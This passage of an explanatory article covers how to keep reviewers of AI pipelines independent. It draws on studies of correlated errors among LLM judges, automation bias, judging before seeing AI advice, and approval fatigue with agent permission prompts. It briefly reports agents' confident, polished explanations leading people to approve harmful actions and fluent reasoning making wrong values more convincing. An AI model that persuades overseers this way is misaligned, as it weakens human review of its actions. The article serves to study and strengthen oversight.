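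Agents can also act far faster than people can respond, as the security company Adversa AI points out, so a person watching a live feed is a weak checkpoint. A program that holds the irreversible action until someone approves it is safer. That person must still judge the action on its merits. OWASP lists a separate risk for this step because agents' confident, polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions.

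## Keeping a reviewer's judgement independent

A person who approves refunds usually starts by reading what the pipeline concluded, such as "customer verified, refund $180 to account 48213". This makes the reviewer one more stage in the sequence. Like the third loan reviewer, they see an earlier decision before forming their own view, and copying it may give them the best chance of being right. Suppose the pipeline is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and the reviewer's own quick check is right 85% of the time (odds of 5.7 to 1). Even when the quick check suggests a mistake, the odds are more than 3 to 1 that the pipeline is right. A reviewer who only wants to be right will therefore approve every refund, and the review will catch no mistakes.

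### Two checks that miss the same errors

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, an error gets past both 4% of the time. Checks often have correlated errors, which means that they fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. In that case

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checks each miss a fraction m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a fraction m² + ρm(1 − m) of errors. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same errors. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of errors, three times as many as if their misses were independent.

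The first check misses 20% of errors. The second catches 80% of all errors but only 40% of those the first missed, so 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% get past both. A less accurate second check can be just as useful if it fails on different cases. An independent one that catches only 40% of all errors would also leave 12%.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a different company's model as the reviewer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they examined the questions that both got wrong.

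When two models both answered a question on the first leaderboard incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

These percentages show why a reviewer that works out its own answer may still approve a wrong one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. The percentages are not values of ρ, though, because they leave out how often both models err.

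Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for a total agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

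Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

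The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checks gives a similar figure. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and ρ is 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases, which is 7.4 times the 0.64% expected from independent judges.

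For a panel of n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three frontier judges provide 3 / 2.12, or 1.4, effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.2 for a panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

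Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between reviewers. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of a majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than either, at 93.3%. The mixed panel did worse than those three because its small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so a developer who chose reviewers for independence alone would have picked the less accurate panel.

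Correlation between models' errors may also depend on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models made different kinds of errors when checking agents' work against a written list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 became lenient and Claude stayed strict.

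### A different model or the original source

A developer can make a model reviewer more independent by changing the model or by giving it evidence from outside the pipeline.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the first option with 37 models on nine benchmarks. In their setup, one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. They measured

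verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. A reviewer that accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones raises accuracy among the accepted answers to 0.54 / 0.66 = 82%, a gain of 22 points. A reviewer that accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones raises it only to 64%. Models checking their own answers tended to behave like the second reviewer. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and usually largest when it checked a model from a different family. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but no better at checking their own.

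A small experiment by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similar advantage. Its 30 documents and programs, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, contained 150 planted errors. One review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model in a fresh session.

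Access to the source made a larger difference in tests reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho. In one case, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they did not give the cost. A judge that was shown only this answer flagged no error in three attempts. When it was also shown the passages, it identified a price per square foot in one of them.

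Three judges with very different prices checked a set of claims, with and without the source documents. The score is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judges | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.565 | 0.775 |
| Highest score | 0.587 | 0.795 |

Showing the judge the source moved the score by about 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for changing the judge. In another test, a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

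A reviewer that cannot see the source can make answers worse if the pipeline acts on its comments. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, models revised answers to detailed instructions using feedback from a judge that could not see those instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were simply told to revise, it rose from 84% to 87%.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, separated the source from the agent's own account of its work. The study took correct runs of agents working with simulated patient records and planted one error in each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six models then judged the faulty copies and the correct originals. Detection was scored as

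Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything scores zero. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges could already see the agent's actions, adding the data the record system returned raised Δ by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and lowered Δ by 0.18 for misreported values, apparently because a fluent explanation made a wrong number more convincing.

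Adding more judges hardly helped. All six together scored about 0.85, against 0.81 for the best one. Adding a simple program that checked runs against fixed rules was more useful. The program found only 71% of the errors and a majority of the judges found 87%, but together they found 97%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 0.29 × 0.13 = 3.8% of the errors, which is close to the actual 3%, so their misses were almost unrelated. For example, the judges caught every wrong medical code, and the program missed them all. The test can't measure how often the program raises false alarms, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs.

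A reviewer also needs good evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims. The model was right on 87.3% with the correct evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with the results of a basic keyword search. A reviewer that receives only the documents the pipeline found may therefore do worse than one that receives nothing, and it will share any error in the search. A reviewer that can do its own search avoids this. In *CommunityFact* (2026), another test of fact-checking, every model without web access scored below the weakest model with it.

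Even a reviewer with the right evidence may not report what it finds. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had models write court rulings from material in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. With the correct record available, only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings adopted the error, but the models openly corrected it in 9% of cases, or 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. Similarly, Ghafouri read 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the reviewer's explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record. A developer should therefore ask the reviewer to list every discrepancy as well as give a verdict.

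### When people follow wrong advice

People who review a machine's output tend to accept its recommendations and overlook evidence against them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that demonstrates this clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

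| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training may not be enough to keep a reviewer's judgement independent. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

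Advice can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. They switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. But when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation, they kept their answer only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without one. The cases with citations may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. People seem to trust an answer more because it has a citation next to it, whereas a reviewer who opens the source first can use it as evidence.

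The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Adopting an AI error demonstrably harmed the diagnosis in 12 observations (0.2%), or one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. This is a far smaller share than the mammography study might suggest. That study had an error rate of 30% and was designed to mislead, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how often it causes mistakes in practice.

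### Judging before seeing the answer

An obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessment.

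The first group reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, and the second group reported 65%. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Judging first took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per image against 152, though times varied a lot between people.

The second group hardly used the advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This made them less likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues show the trade-off for the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree:

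| | AI shown with the image | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

By these figures, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. At that rate, judging first is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These thresholds are rough because the differences are small relative to their uncertainty. Still, the method seems better suited to payments and prescriptions than to every draft email.

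The radiologists who judged first also liked the tool less. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Those reluctant to use it in future complained that it did not fit smoothly into their work.

Other evidence on whether reviewers should decide before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide first has reduced over-reliance, but Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment that found no such effect. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

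Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008. A sample from a crime scene is often faint or contains DNA from several people, so the analyst has to decide which signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may count a faint signal as real because it matches. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the sample and records the result before seeing the profile. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, lets analysts revise their interpretation afterwards but requires them to document the change. The analyst still gets all the relevant information eventually, and the record shows which conclusions came from the sample alone.

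### What approval rates show

Many AI agents rely on a weaker kind of review, in which a person clicks "approve" before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic figures reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A summary of the same research on jc-aiwiki gives an interruption rate of 5% after about ten sessions and about 9% among experienced users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the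 agent and stepping in.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and users reject 7, the harmful one may or may not be among them. To measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests, a developer has to plant some that a careful reviewer should reject, in a test system where approving them does no damage. The developer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. Asking less often, and only about actions that matter, would at least give people time to look at the evidence.

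### A review procedure

These results suggest a procedure for the few outputs that justify the cost. Take the research agent that reported revenue of $3.6 billion instead of $4.2 billion:

1. The reviewer receives the user's question and finds or opens the original source, here the company's annual report. They do not see the pipeline's answer, reasoning or confidence.
2. They record their own answer, where they found it and how sure they are: "$4.2 billion, income statement, 95%". The system keeps this entry unchanged.
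3. The system reveals the pipeline's answer with its provenance, the record of which source or step it came from: "$3.6 billion, press release".
4. If the answers agree, the pipeline continues. If not, a second person compares the two sources without knowing which answer came from the pipeline, and records the reason for the decision.

The second person is there because first reviewers seldom change their minds, as the radiologists showed. In this example, the second person would open the press release and see that its figure is for the previous year.

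The reviewer should start from the user's question because a source chosen by the pipeline may reflect the pipeline's mistake, as in the refund to the wrong customer. The reviewer's verdict adds evidence only if the reviewer, like the guinea pigs in the cascade model, decides without seeing earlier verdicts.

The same steps work for a model reviewer, which needs a fresh session without the pipeline's transcript. A program can then compare the two answers. Reviewers can't write their own version of a long report, but they can look up the three or four figures that its conclusion depends on.

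Suppose the pipeline and the reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 18%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 9%. The correlated reviewer disagrees with the pipeline half as often but lets through up to five and a half times as many errors. A low rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence of quality unless someone also checks a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

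### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

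These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the December 2027 date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

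Article 14 doesn't specify whether a reviewer should judge before or after seeing the system's answer. A company could comply with much of the article by warning staff about automation bias and giving them an override button. But the physicians who had taken a course on AI still did worse when given flawed advice.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person misses 20% of false matches, independent checks would let through 4%. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and copies it, 20% get through, the same as with one person.
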